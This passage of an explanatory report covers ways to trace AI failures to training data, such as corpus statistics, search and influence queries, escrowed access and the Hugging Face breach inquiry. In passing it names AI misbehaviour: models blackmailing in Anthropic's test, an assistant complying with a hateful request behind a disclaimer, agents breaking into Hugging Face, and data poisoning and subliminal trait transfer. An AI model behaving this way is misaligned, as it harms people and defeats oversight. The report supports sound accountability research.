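Dates are more useful for ruling out causes. OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins on April 29, 2026. GPT-5.5 had gone on the European market on April 23, so neither that explanation nor the press coverage that followed can have caused its goblin habit at launch. OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra in August, so if that model mentions goblins, articles about the earlier models' goblins are one possible reason. Similarly, a model whose training data run past the first reports of the blackmail test may have been trained on accounts of the test, which would make its behavior in that scenario harder to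 interpret.

When a summary links to public datasets, a researcher can search their text. This works best when the developer names the exact version and publishes its filters, as the Apertus team did for version 1. The search shows only whether a text was in the training data, but a researcher can then calculate influence scores for the text if the weights are public, or train a smaller model without it.

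The names of the models that wrote synthetic data may be the most useful item for safety research. For Olmo 3's sycophancy, a complete summary would have named both Qwen models that wrote the preference pairs, but not which one wrote the accepted answers. A researcher could easily have guessed which one did and tested that guess on a model of her own. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 for GPT-6 Astra, so when GPT-6 Astra misbehaves, a researcher can check whether any of those three does the same thing, for as long as OpenAI keeps them available.

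## Statistics about the training data

A developer could tell outsiders much more, without releasing any text, by publishing statistics, meaning counts and proportions that software computes over the data actually used in training. A narrative summary describes the data only in words. The statement "We filtered out dangerous medical advice" is true whether the filter removed ten pages or ten million, and a count of the removed pages would show which. The size bands in the EU template are also based on a count, but they are very coarse.

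Software for computing statistics about training data has existed for years. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) ran sixteen kinds of analysis on ten large corpora, doing the counting on one large server. It reported facts that the corpora's own descriptions had left out. For example, about half the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's Llama, were duplicates, and the corpus contained every test question from COPA, a reasoning benchmark.

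For someone tracing a failure such as the chatbot's home remedy, these statistics would probably be the most useful:

| Statistic | What it could reveal about the remedy |
|---|---|
| Share of tokens by source and by training stage | Whether forum text was in the fine-tuning data or only in pretraining |
| Repetitions | Whether the model trained on the posts once or many times |
| Frequency of terms and topics | How often the remedy's name appears at each stage |
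| Share flagged by a classifier | How much of the medical text looks like dangerous advice |
| What the filters removed | Whether they took out warnings against the remedy |
| Changes between two versions | Which of these numbers moved when the chatbot began recommending it |

Developers need to report each dataset's share of the tokens separately for each training stage. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, against 5.93 trillion in pretraining. A dataset that supplied a tenth of the post-training tokens would be only 0.07 percent of the total, so a single table for all stages would make it look negligible. Ettinger and colleagues give separate figures for each stage, and for midtraining they also list how much text was available. For example, they used 5 billion of the 16.8 billion tokens available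 in one collection of synthetic instructions.

The share of documents flagged for a problem depends heavily on the tool used to find it. Elazar and colleagues used a classifier to look for toxic language, and it flagged between 1 and 16.5 percent of documents, depending on the corpus. A taxonomy of toxic language flagged between 0.01 and 16.6 percent. They also searched a set of image captions for phone numbers, but only 7 percent of the matches in a hand-checked sample were real. Outsiders can compare two developers' figures only if both used the same tool, and they would also need to know its error rate.

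### Counting a phrase at each stage

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) used counts to find out where chatbots learn to deny having feelings. The counts, given in occurrences per billion tokens, cover two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma, and two post-training datasets for OLMo 2.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example answers | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
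| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first two phrases are far more common in post-training, while the third, an ordinary human complaint, is less common there. Šekrst also tested a small OLMo 2 model at many checkpoints. After the words "As an AI language model, I don't have", the probability of "feelings" was 0.1 percent at the end of pretraining and 25 percent after fine-tuning on the example answers. The checkpoint results are stronger evidence, but the counts alone would have pointed to the right stage. A developer could publish a table like this without releasing any documents.

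The rates are more informative here than the totals. Dolma has about 2.6 trillion tokens, so 0.28 per billion comes to roughly 730 occurrences of "as an AI language model". The example answers contain roughly 1,700, in a dataset about 4,000 times smaller. A table of totals would have made the two stages look similar. (Dolma is only a stand-in for OLMo 2's exact pretraining data, but the rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, which leaves plenty of room for error.)

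Counts did not explain another change that Šekrst noticed. Before fine-tuning, the model on average assigned higher probability to sentences like "I feel anxious today" than to ones like "You feel anxious today", and afterwards the reverse was true. First-person wording was also less dominant in the fine-tuning data than in pretraining, so someone who had only the averages would probably have wrongly concluded that frequency explained the change. But for the seven sentences that could be compared, the correlation between the change in frequency and the change in the model was −0.38, whereas that explanation predicts a positive correlation. Seven sentences are too few to settle the question, and Šekrst draws no conclusion.

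### Comparing models that differ in one proportion

Suppose two models had the same training, except that one got more text of a certain kind. If they behave differently, the extra text is the likely cause. The removal test applies the same reasoning to a particular set of documents instead of a proportion.

Tice and colleagues built models that come close to this ideal. The documents about well-behaved AIs that lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent added about 1 percent to the data at each stage, with 5 billion tokens on top of 500 billion in pretraining and 500 million on top of 50 billion in midtraining. The team had written no matching documents for 1,503 of the test's 4,174 questions. On those questions, misaligned choices still fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had not simply memorized answers. A gap also remained after both models went through identical post-training.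 When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time and the ordinary model 34 percent.

The timing of the documents mattered as well as their share. In another version, the team added only 500 million tokens of these documents, in a short extra stage after midtraining. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on about ten times as many of these tokens throughout. Kutasov and colleagues also added their data after pretraining, and significantly improved Claude with 14 million tokens of stories, which would be 0.00014 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A published share of text about AI would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing when the model trained on it.

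An outsider also can't assume that doubling the share of flagged data doubles its effect. Tice and colleagues compared models with and without the extra 1 percent and tested no amounts in between. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks that each had an intended and a misaligned version, and varied the misaligned share of pretraining in four steps from 32.5 to 100 percent. The share had little effect on how broadly misbehavior spread after later fine-tuning on bad examples for an easy task, but it seemed to matter for a harder one. The relationship can even reverse during training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text were more toxic at first but easier to detoxify afterwards. A finished model could therefore behave well even if a high share of its training data was flagged.

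Most outside researchers can't afford to train such models, so they would have to compare ones that developers have already built. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compared 92 open models. Its predictions of test scores were 3 to 28 percent more accurate when they used the models' design and data mix as well as their size and number of training tokens. Models that seemed to have trained on more web text tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness. The team then trained small models on different mixes, and the results mostly agreed, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50 percent web text than with 30. Liu and colleagues say that causal claims need such experiments, partly because popular designs and data mixes change together over time.

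For many of the 92 models, the data mix was not fully public. To estimate it, the team had each model generate thousands of texts without a prompt and sorted them by type. Where the true share of web text was known, the estimates correlated with it at 0.92. Anyone who can run a base model can therefore roughly estimate the shares of its main sources, so a developer that publishes only those shares adds fairly little. Such estimates won't reveal repetitions, rare terms or what the filters removed.

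When researchers compare only a few models, many statistics can match a failure by chance. Suppose three chatbots recommend the remedy at different rates, and their developers each publish the same 30 statistics about their training data. There are six ways to rank three models, so an unrelated statistic has a one in six chance of ranking them in the same order as their recommendation rates. If all 30 statistics were unrelated to the remedy, about five would still match.

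Comparing more models would reduce the role of chance but would not separate causes that occur together. A developer that uses more forum text may also use a different grader or a newer set of example answers. Because shares add up to 100 percent, a larger share of forum text also means a smaller share of something else. Two successive versions of one developer's model usually make a better comparison because less has changed between them, but they rarely differ in only one way.

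Comparing models also fails if the suspected cause is present in every model's training data. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 all resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test, and all three had probably trained on plenty of fiction about evil AI. If such fiction made up about the same share of each corpus, publishing those shares would not help test Anthropic's explanation.

### 250 documents in 10 trillion tokens

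Suppose the chatbot learned the remedy from 250 forum posts of 1,000 tokens each, in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The posts' share is

250 × 1,000 / 10,000,000,000,000 = 0.0000025 percent.

A table that rounds percentages to two decimal places would list any source with fewer than 500 million tokens as 0.00%. The forum would need 2,000 times as many posts to appear as more than zero.

Even a small share of the training data can matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a small, roughly constant number of documents can implant a behavior in a model, however large the corpus. An investigator would need the number of documents for this kind of failure, because a table of shares would not help.

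Other effects do depend on the share. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each. A model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted text less well than one trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies. When the insertions stopped after the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized the inserted text. A researcher who doesn't yet know how a failure arose would therefore want to know the number of copies, the size of the corpus and when in training the copies appeared.

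Narrower tables make rare documents easier to see. If the corpus had 10 million tokens about the same ailment, the 250 posts would make up 2.5 percent of those tokens. But a developer can't publish a table for every ailment, and it has no reason to choose this one before a failure comes to light. Similarly, OpenAI could have kept its tasks private and still published the proportion of datasets in which the reward favored creature words, but it only thought to calculate that figure after people had noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins.

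### Noise that protects privacy

Even a count can reveal private information about someone. Suppose a developer reports that its training data contains three posts about a rare disease in a small town, then reports two after a resident asks it to delete his data. Anyone who knows about the request can work out that he wrote about the disease.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published numbers. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency, which has issued guidelines for judging how well a product protects people. The formal guarantee compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in one person's data. If *M* is the procedure that produces the published number, then for any set of possible results *O*,

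P(*M*(*D*) in *O*) ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × P(*M*(*D′*) in *O*).

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At *ε* = 0.1, including one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. For a count, the usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with

scale of the noise = sensitivity / *ε*.

The sensitivity is the most that one person's data could change the count, and the scale is the average size of the error. If each person wrote at most one post, the sensitivity is 1, and at *ε* = 0.1 the average error is 1/0.1 = 10 posts. An error that size makes no practical difference to a count of 4 million, but a true count of 3 might come out as 12 or −6, and a reader couldn't distinguish it from zero.

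The 250 posts about the remedy would still be visible with an average error of 10. But on a forum where one person may have written 50 of the posts, the sensitivity is 50 and the average error is 500, which is enough to hide all 250. Raising *ε* to 1 would cut the error to 50 and make the posts visible again, but it would also weaken the guarantee, because one person's data could then make a result 2.7 times as likely.

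If one person wrote all 250 posts, no setting can both protect that person and reveal the posts. The guarantee requires the published number to look much the same whether or not that person's data are included, but the investigator needs it to show whether the posts are there.

Publishing more counts makes the problem worse, because each one reveals more about the same people. In the simplest accounting, the values of *ε* add up. A developer that wanted to publish 1,000 counts with a total *ε* of 1 would have to use an *ε* of 0.001 for each. Even with a sensitivity of 1, the average error would then be 1,000 posts per count.

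Many useful statistics don't need this protection. The share of synthetic mathematics in midtraining, or the proportion of tasks on which a grader favored a certain word, reveals little or nothing about any individual. Developers could publish such figures exactly and add noise only to counts of what people wrote.

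## Query interfaces to training data

A query interface lets outside researchers ask questions about a developer's training data without receiving a copy of it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous home remedy, for example, a researcher can then query the data about that remedy, which published statistics don't allow.

Such an interface can offer three kinds of query. Exact text search returns how often a given string of words occurs in the training data, usually with some of the passages that contain it. Search by meaning returns the documents closest in meaning to a given text, even if they use different words. An influence query takes a prompt and the model's output and returns the training examples with the highest influence scores. For the remedy, exact text search would find posts that contain a sentence from the chatbot's advice, and search by meaning would also find posts that recommend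 the same thing in other words. An influence query might return an example that doesn't mention the remedy at all.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that avoids this by sorting the corpus in advance. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in the alphabetical order of the words that start there. For the text "to be or not to be", with the words numbered from 1 to 6, the sorted list looks like this:

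| Starting position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

The suffix array is the left-hand column. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so "to be" takes up the last two rows. To count a phrase, the software only has to find the first and last rows that begin with it. It checks the middle row, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats with that half. About 42 halvings are enough for 4.6 trillion tokens, and a corpus a thousand times larger would need ten more.

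The index stores the text and the positions, but not the right-hand column, which the software can look up. The index takes seven bytes per token. Indexing RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took one server about two days and used 10 terabytes of disk. The engine could count a phrase of any length in less than 20 milliseconds on average. A developer with 10 trillion tokens would need about 70 terabytes, which is a trivial expense for a company that can train a model on that much text.

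### From an answer to its training text

A researcher who starts from a chatbot's answer doesn't know which of its phrases to search for. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a service that uses infini-gram to check the whole answer. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, covering pretraining, midtraining and post-training. It works in five steps:

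1. For each position in the answer, the software finds the longest run of tokens starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. A single lookup is enough, because the best match is always next to the place where the answer's own text would fall in the sorted list. The software drops runs that are part of longer ones, that continue past the end of a sentence, or that begin or end in the middle of a word.
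2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products, which tend to be long and unusual. It keeps one run for every 20 tokens, or about 23 for an average answer.
3. For each of these runs, it retrieves up to ten passages of 80 tokens. If the run occurs more than ten times, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and passages that come from the same document.
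5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the answer.

In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps, which take the most computing, averaged 4.46 seconds. The user sees the matching text highlighted in the answer and can open each document to read up to 500 tokens of context.

In April 2025, Ai2 offered OLMoTrace to the public for its three flagship models and released the core code. Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's full training data could run the same service, so commercial developers could do so with existing methods. The infini-gram team also opened a public page for searching open corpora such as RedPajama and Dolma, but for a closed model, a match there shows only that the developer could have used the text.

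### What exact search finds and misses

Exact search works well for tracing copied falsehoods. In one OLMoTrace example, Olmo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in the training data. For most pretraining documents, it can also show the original web page's URL. If the chatbot had copied its remedy from the health forum, a researcher could find the post and check whether it was a joke or a warning.

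Repeated phrases are also easy to find. When Olmo solved a mathematics competition problem, one line of its calculation matched the post-training data word for word. Such a match can indicate which training stage a phrase came from, as Šekrst's counts did for "as an AI language model".

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A model may also have copied a document even when the search finds no match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token fragments, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below another search method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Every new name broke the match, leaving short pieces that many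 files share. A model could therefore reproduce an insecure program with new variable names that keep exact search from finding the original.

### Similar examples and influential ones

Search by meaning handles such changes better. The software turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, then finds the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. One version, RepSim, takes these numbers from the activations of the model under investigation.

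Li, Le and colleagues compared RepSim with two influence methods, LoGRA and their own LoRIF, on the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 7B, using 1,000 of the model's answers as queries. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how relevant the top example was to each query, from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (nearly identical). The tail-patch score is the rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on the top examples.

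| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch score | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim (meaning) | 2.83 | 0.14% | 17 GiB | 7 seconds |
| LoGRA (influence) | 2.49 | 0.55% | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| LoRIF (influence) | 3.04 | 0.99% | 647 GiB | 8 minutes |

RepSim's examples looked more relevant than LoGRA's, but training on them had only about a quarter as much effect. A researcher who judged the services by how relevant their results looked would have preferred RepSim.

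Influence queries also return many examples that look useless. The top example was completely irrelevant for 18 percent of queries with LoRIF and 32 percent with LoGRA. For a question about groups of matrices, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password, which is probably just an error.

Li, Le and colleagues also describe a safety case in which an odd result may have been informative. They looked for training examples that LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked first for many queries but that RepSim did not retrieve. In one, a user asked for a monologue attacking LGBTQ+ people, set in a distant future where such writing was acceptable. The assistant reasoned that it should be careful and added a disclaimer, but still wrote the monologue.

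The queries that led to this example concerned sensitive subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse, a negligence case and inappropriate family dynamics. They weren't jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. RepSim returned examples on similar topics, but these had much less effect in the tail-patch test. Li, Le and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying. A developer could rewrite the example's answer as a refusal and test whether the model's behavior improved.

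They don't report trying this, so the case doesn't establish that the example caused anything. The agreement between LoRIF and LoGRA is also weaker evidence than it seems, because LoRIF builds on LoGRA's method and could share its errors. The team looked specifically for cases where the influence methods disagreed with RepSim, so this case doesn't show how often influence queries find something that search by meaning misses.

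*Follow the Gradient* (2026) takes a similar approach to fine-tuning data that look harmless but make a model easier to jailbreak. Its gradient method identifies failed tool calls and direct responses as possible sources, which a reader probably wouldn't suspect. The paper comes with a public tool for checking fine-tuning datasets this way. For insecure code, the gradients of the training examples can match those of the unrelated misbehavior with a score of up to 0.865, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

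Influence queries need a known behavior to trace. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which tests ways of screening training data, leaves them out because there is no misbehavior to trace before fine-tuning. An outside researcher investigating a failure already has a behavior to trace.

Size is a more serious limit. The fine-tuning set in the comparison has roughly 2.2 million examples, while Olmo 3's pool has 9.7 billion web documents. If storage and time grew in proportion to the number of examples, LoRIF would need about 3,000 terabytes for the web documents and more than three weeks to answer 1,000 queries on the same hardware. Calculating all the gradients beforehand would also take a very large amount of compute. RepSim would need about 80 terabytes. A developer could therefore offer exact search and search by meaning for all its training data, but influence queries are realistic mainly for post-training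 data.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

Some causes of model failures can't be found by reading the training text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a subliminal learning experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls. They give it a few numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362, and ask it to continue the list with up to ten more. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tune a "student" on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model but never receives the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the owl.

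The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats. The students named the cat as their favorite animal 3 percent of the time when all the weights could change, and 87 percent of the time under the most restrictive form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a common method that uses fewer computing resources and limits how the weights can change.

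Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because other ways of restraining the training also strengthened the effect, as did adding more lists. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference but needed far more data.

Nief and colleagues found that a student model's preference can weaken when the prompt differs from those used in fine-tuning. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers about favorite animals when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in fine-tuning. Without that instruction, it mentioned wolves in 13 percent, close to the 9 percent for a model with no such training. An investigator who tested the student without the instruction could easily miss the preference.

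Cloud and colleagues concluded that number lists transmit a trait only if the teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary but makes a big difference. They used small models and compared each student with controls trained on lists from a teacher with no special preference. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students favored the teacher's animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, only 19 percent beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the lists carry the trait partly through features of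 the teacher's internals that other models don't share.

A search for "owl" in these lists of numbers would return nothing, and a search by meaning would find only other lists of numbers. An influence query uses gradients, so it could in principle rank the right lists highly, but a researcher reading them would see no reason to suspect them.

The frequencies of the numbers might reveal the preference in some cases. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred equally often, and these still transmitted 40 to 92 percent of the preference in their Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. To notice unusual frequencies, though, an investigator would need comparable lists from the same model without the preference. The name of the model that wrote the data is a more practical clue, especially if that model shares a base model with the one that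 misbehaves. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra names the models that wrote its data but doesn't state whether they share a base model with it.

Reading the data reveals more in a variant called phantom transfer, where the teacher model answers ordinary instructions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. In this variant the trait can pass between different base models, but Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of it in the text.

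Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, also showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues, who taught a model to answer in German by training it on lists of numbers, showed that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. An interface that covers only part of the training data may therefore not be enough to find the cause of a failure.

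### Rebuilding the data one query at a time

Every search result discloses a little of the data, and a user can reconstruct a document by running many queries. Infini-gram can return the tokens that follow a given phrase in the corpus. Someone who knew the opening words of a private document could enter them, append the returned token, and repeat. Once the phrase was long enough to occur only in that document, every further result would be the document's next token. At a fifth of a second per query, recovering a 1,000-token document would take about three minutes.

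Returning only counts would slow this down but not prevent it. The user could try likely next words, perhaps suggested by a language model, and keep the one whose count was above zero.

Copying text is much faster when search results include passages. If a service like OLMoTrace accepted any text as a query and returned 80 tokens with the match in the middle, each result would reveal about 40 new tokens on each side. A user could search for the last few words of each passage to get the next one, collecting 1,000 tokens in about 25 queries. Copying all 4.6 trillion tokens this way would take about 115 billion queries, or more than 16,000 years at 4.46 seconds each. A limit on the number of queries therefore protects the corpus as a whole well but does little to stop someone from copying a particular document.

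Ai2 publishes Olmo's training data, so it has no reason to restrict searches of it. A commercial developer with licensed archives or users' conversations in its training data would probably want to limit the number of queries, shorten the results and log what people search for. Each of these measures makes it harder to investigate a failure.

Query limits are a problem because researchers usually need to trace more than one answer to explain a failure. At 100 queries a day, tracing the 440 answers that Paulo and colleagues used to measure misalignment would take five days. A researcher would also need to trace some normal answers for comparison, and to start again with each new hypothesis.

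Shortened results can hide the cause. Suppose a sentence about the remedy occurs in 10,000 training documents, 250 of them from the health forum. If the service returns ten at random, the chance that none comes from the forum is 78 percent. An 80-token passage might also cut off a warning at the end of a post. In preference data, it might omit whether the answer was accepted or rejected, and the two have opposite implications for the investigation. Developers could avoid much of this by also returning the total number of matches for each source and training stage, which would reveal very little of the text.

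A developer that logs queries can notice when someone is rebuilding a document piece by piece. It can also learn from the logs what an outside researcher suspects, possibly months before she publishes. The developer might then fix the problem, which is good for users, but it might also withdraw the version of the model she was studying. If she was following a tip from an employee, the developer could use her searches to help work out who had talked to her. An independent host could keep the logs and show them to the developer only when there were signs of copying.

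These measures are all meant to limit what a researcher can piece together from results she sees one at a time. If her code could instead run where the data is stored and she received only the final counts or scores, the code could use the full text of every match without showing it to her.

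## Supervised and escrowed access

Supervised access, including escrow, lets a researcher's code run on the full text of the training data without giving her a copy to keep. The arrangements differ in who holds the data, who runs the code and who approves the output.

| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who runs the code | Who approves the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | The developer | The researcher, on a locked-down machine | The developer, sometimes with a court to settle disputes |
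| Remote execution | The developer | The developer, after reading the code | The developer |
| Secure enclave | A sealed part of a processor | The enclave, once both sides have approved the code | Both sides, in advance |
| Escrow | An independent third party | The third party, or the researcher under its supervision | The third party, under agreed conditions |
| Embedded researcher | The developer | The researcher, at the developer's offices | The developer, usually through a right to redact |

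A secure enclave keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner, and it can issue a certificate identifying the code it ran. Projects can also combine these arrangements, for example by running code remotely and then letting the researcher read a few results on site.

### A remote-execution study, step by step

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data, tried remote execution on training data with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. EleutherAI acted as the developer and held more than 200,000 documents, mostly ordinary web text. The documents included a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) with a lot of material on three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These were relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.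 An outside evaluator had to find out, without reading the documents, whether they covered these agents.

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same format as the real documents but none of their contents.
2. The evaluator wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. EleutherAI reviewed the program, with the right to ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real documents, which stayed with EleutherAI.
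5. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents that the program flagged, then released a summary of the results but none of the documents.

The program gave a document a high score if it used a search term often and few other documents used that term. The team knew which documents were dangerous, so it could measure the program's precision (the share of flagged documents that were dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous documents that were flagged).

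| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| influenza | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| RSV | 0.11 | 0.60 |

For RSV, about nine in ten flagged documents were false alarms, and the search missed 40 percent of the relevant ones. Many of the missed documents were about products and reagents. Someone who could read them would notice this quickly, but the evaluator saw only the summary. OpenMined suggests that a developer could release a small sample of documents for evaluators to read, and that evaluators should measure their methods' accuracy before running them on hidden data.

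The pilot checked only whether certain material was in the data. But the software can run any Python program, and OpenMined suggests using it on a model's gradients and weights in future. A researcher tracing the home remedy could then submit an influence calculation instead of a keyword search. For her to know what data her program could request, the mock data would have to show how the developer records training stages, accepted and rejected answers, and rewards.

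### Two other pilots

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two more tests of OpenMined's software, neither of which involved a language model's training data. In 2023, researchers studied the French video platform Dailymotion as part of the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content. They used mock data to write code that would test whether the platform's algorithm favored sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on its private records, and the researchers found no disproportionate amplification of these videos.

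The second pilot used a secure enclave. The UK AI Safety Institute wanted to test a model without revealing the test questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model's weights secret. They loaded the questions and weights into the enclave, which ran only evaluation code that both organizations had approved. After setup, the run took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which is small and public, and the biology questions were public too. Beers and Toner say that using the largest models would take significant engineering work. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

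In all of OpenMined's deployments so far, the owner of the data or model could refuse any question. The pilots therefore show that the software works when the owner is willing to answer. A developer may be less willing if it suspects its reward signal caused a scandal. Beers and Toner argue that legislation should require owners to accept some research they would rather decline.

### The reading room in the New York Times lawsuit

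A court has already made OpenAI open its training data to outsiders. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets the rules for inspecting OpenAI's data.

With five days' notice, the publishers' lawyers and experts could work in a secure room on business days from 8:30 to 5:00, using a laptop connected to the computer that held the data. They could not bring in phones, cameras or drives. If they wanted extra software, they had to supply a licensed copy a week ahead, and OpenAI could reject it on reasonable grounds. With notice, OpenAI also had to make a reasonable effort to let their searches run around the clock.

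Their notes could contain file names, counts and match scores, but no training text. To take away an excerpt, they saved it in a folder called "Print Request," and OpenAI had seven business days to hand it over or object. If the two sides couldn't agree, the publishers could take the dispute to the court. The court's order of the same name for Microsoft (2025) set nearly identical rules, but only for data used in post-training.

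These rules would be enough for the first part of an investigation into the home remedy. A researcher could find the forum posts, count how many appeared at each stage of training, and print a few. She couldn't calculate an influence score, because the order covers the data but not the model. She also couldn't publish her findings, because the order restricts even notes about the data to lawyers and approved experts.

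In their motion for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the publishers describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They say OpenAI refused to install some of their software, shut down searches that were still running, and later erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run, so remote execution partly replaced the reading room.

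The publishers also allege that OpenAI told the court it had no efficient way to search for their content when it had already done so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the testimony they rely on is largely redacted in the public documents, which makes the allegation hard to assess. OpenAI disputes their account and says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also says the publishers are complaining about routine practices in heavily contested lawsuits (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

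Whoever is right, a safety researcher could lose her work in the same way, and without a lawsuit she could not ask a judge to intervene. The dispute also suggests that outsiders should ask what analyses a developer has already run. An outsider would have learned more about the goblins from OpenAI's comparison of attempts with and without creature words than from weeks of searching raw text.

### Trusted research environments and escrow

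Medical researchers and statistical agencies have used supervised access for years, through trusted research environments. In England, OpenSAFELY lets approved researchers write code on dummy data and run it on patients' medical records. Staff check the results for anything that could identify a patient before releasing them. These staff usually have little reason to care whether a drug works, whereas a developer checking results about its own model has an interest in what they show.

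Escrow would separate these roles by giving the data to an independent third party. Software companies already use escrow for source code, which the agent releases to customers if, for instance, the company goes out of business. An agreement about training data could give researchers access after a serious incident or at a regulator's request. In the biology pilot, EleutherAI filled a small part of this role by hosting documents that the UK institute had provided.

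Escrow could also preserve evidence. If a developer deposited its data, graders and reinforcement learning logs at the end of training, they would still exist when someone discovered a failure a year later. Storing them would cost little compared with training the model. But calculating influence also requires the model's weights, which developers guard closely. The third party might have to keep the data in a facility approved by the developer, or load the weights into an enclave for each study.

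### The Hugging Face inquiry

An embedded researcher can ask staff what a dataset means and request missing data. The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows that this can be useful, but that much depends on the terms of access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to OpenAI's offices to investigate.

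Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the sole external investigation and point out how limited it was. Three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. (OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its own findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.)

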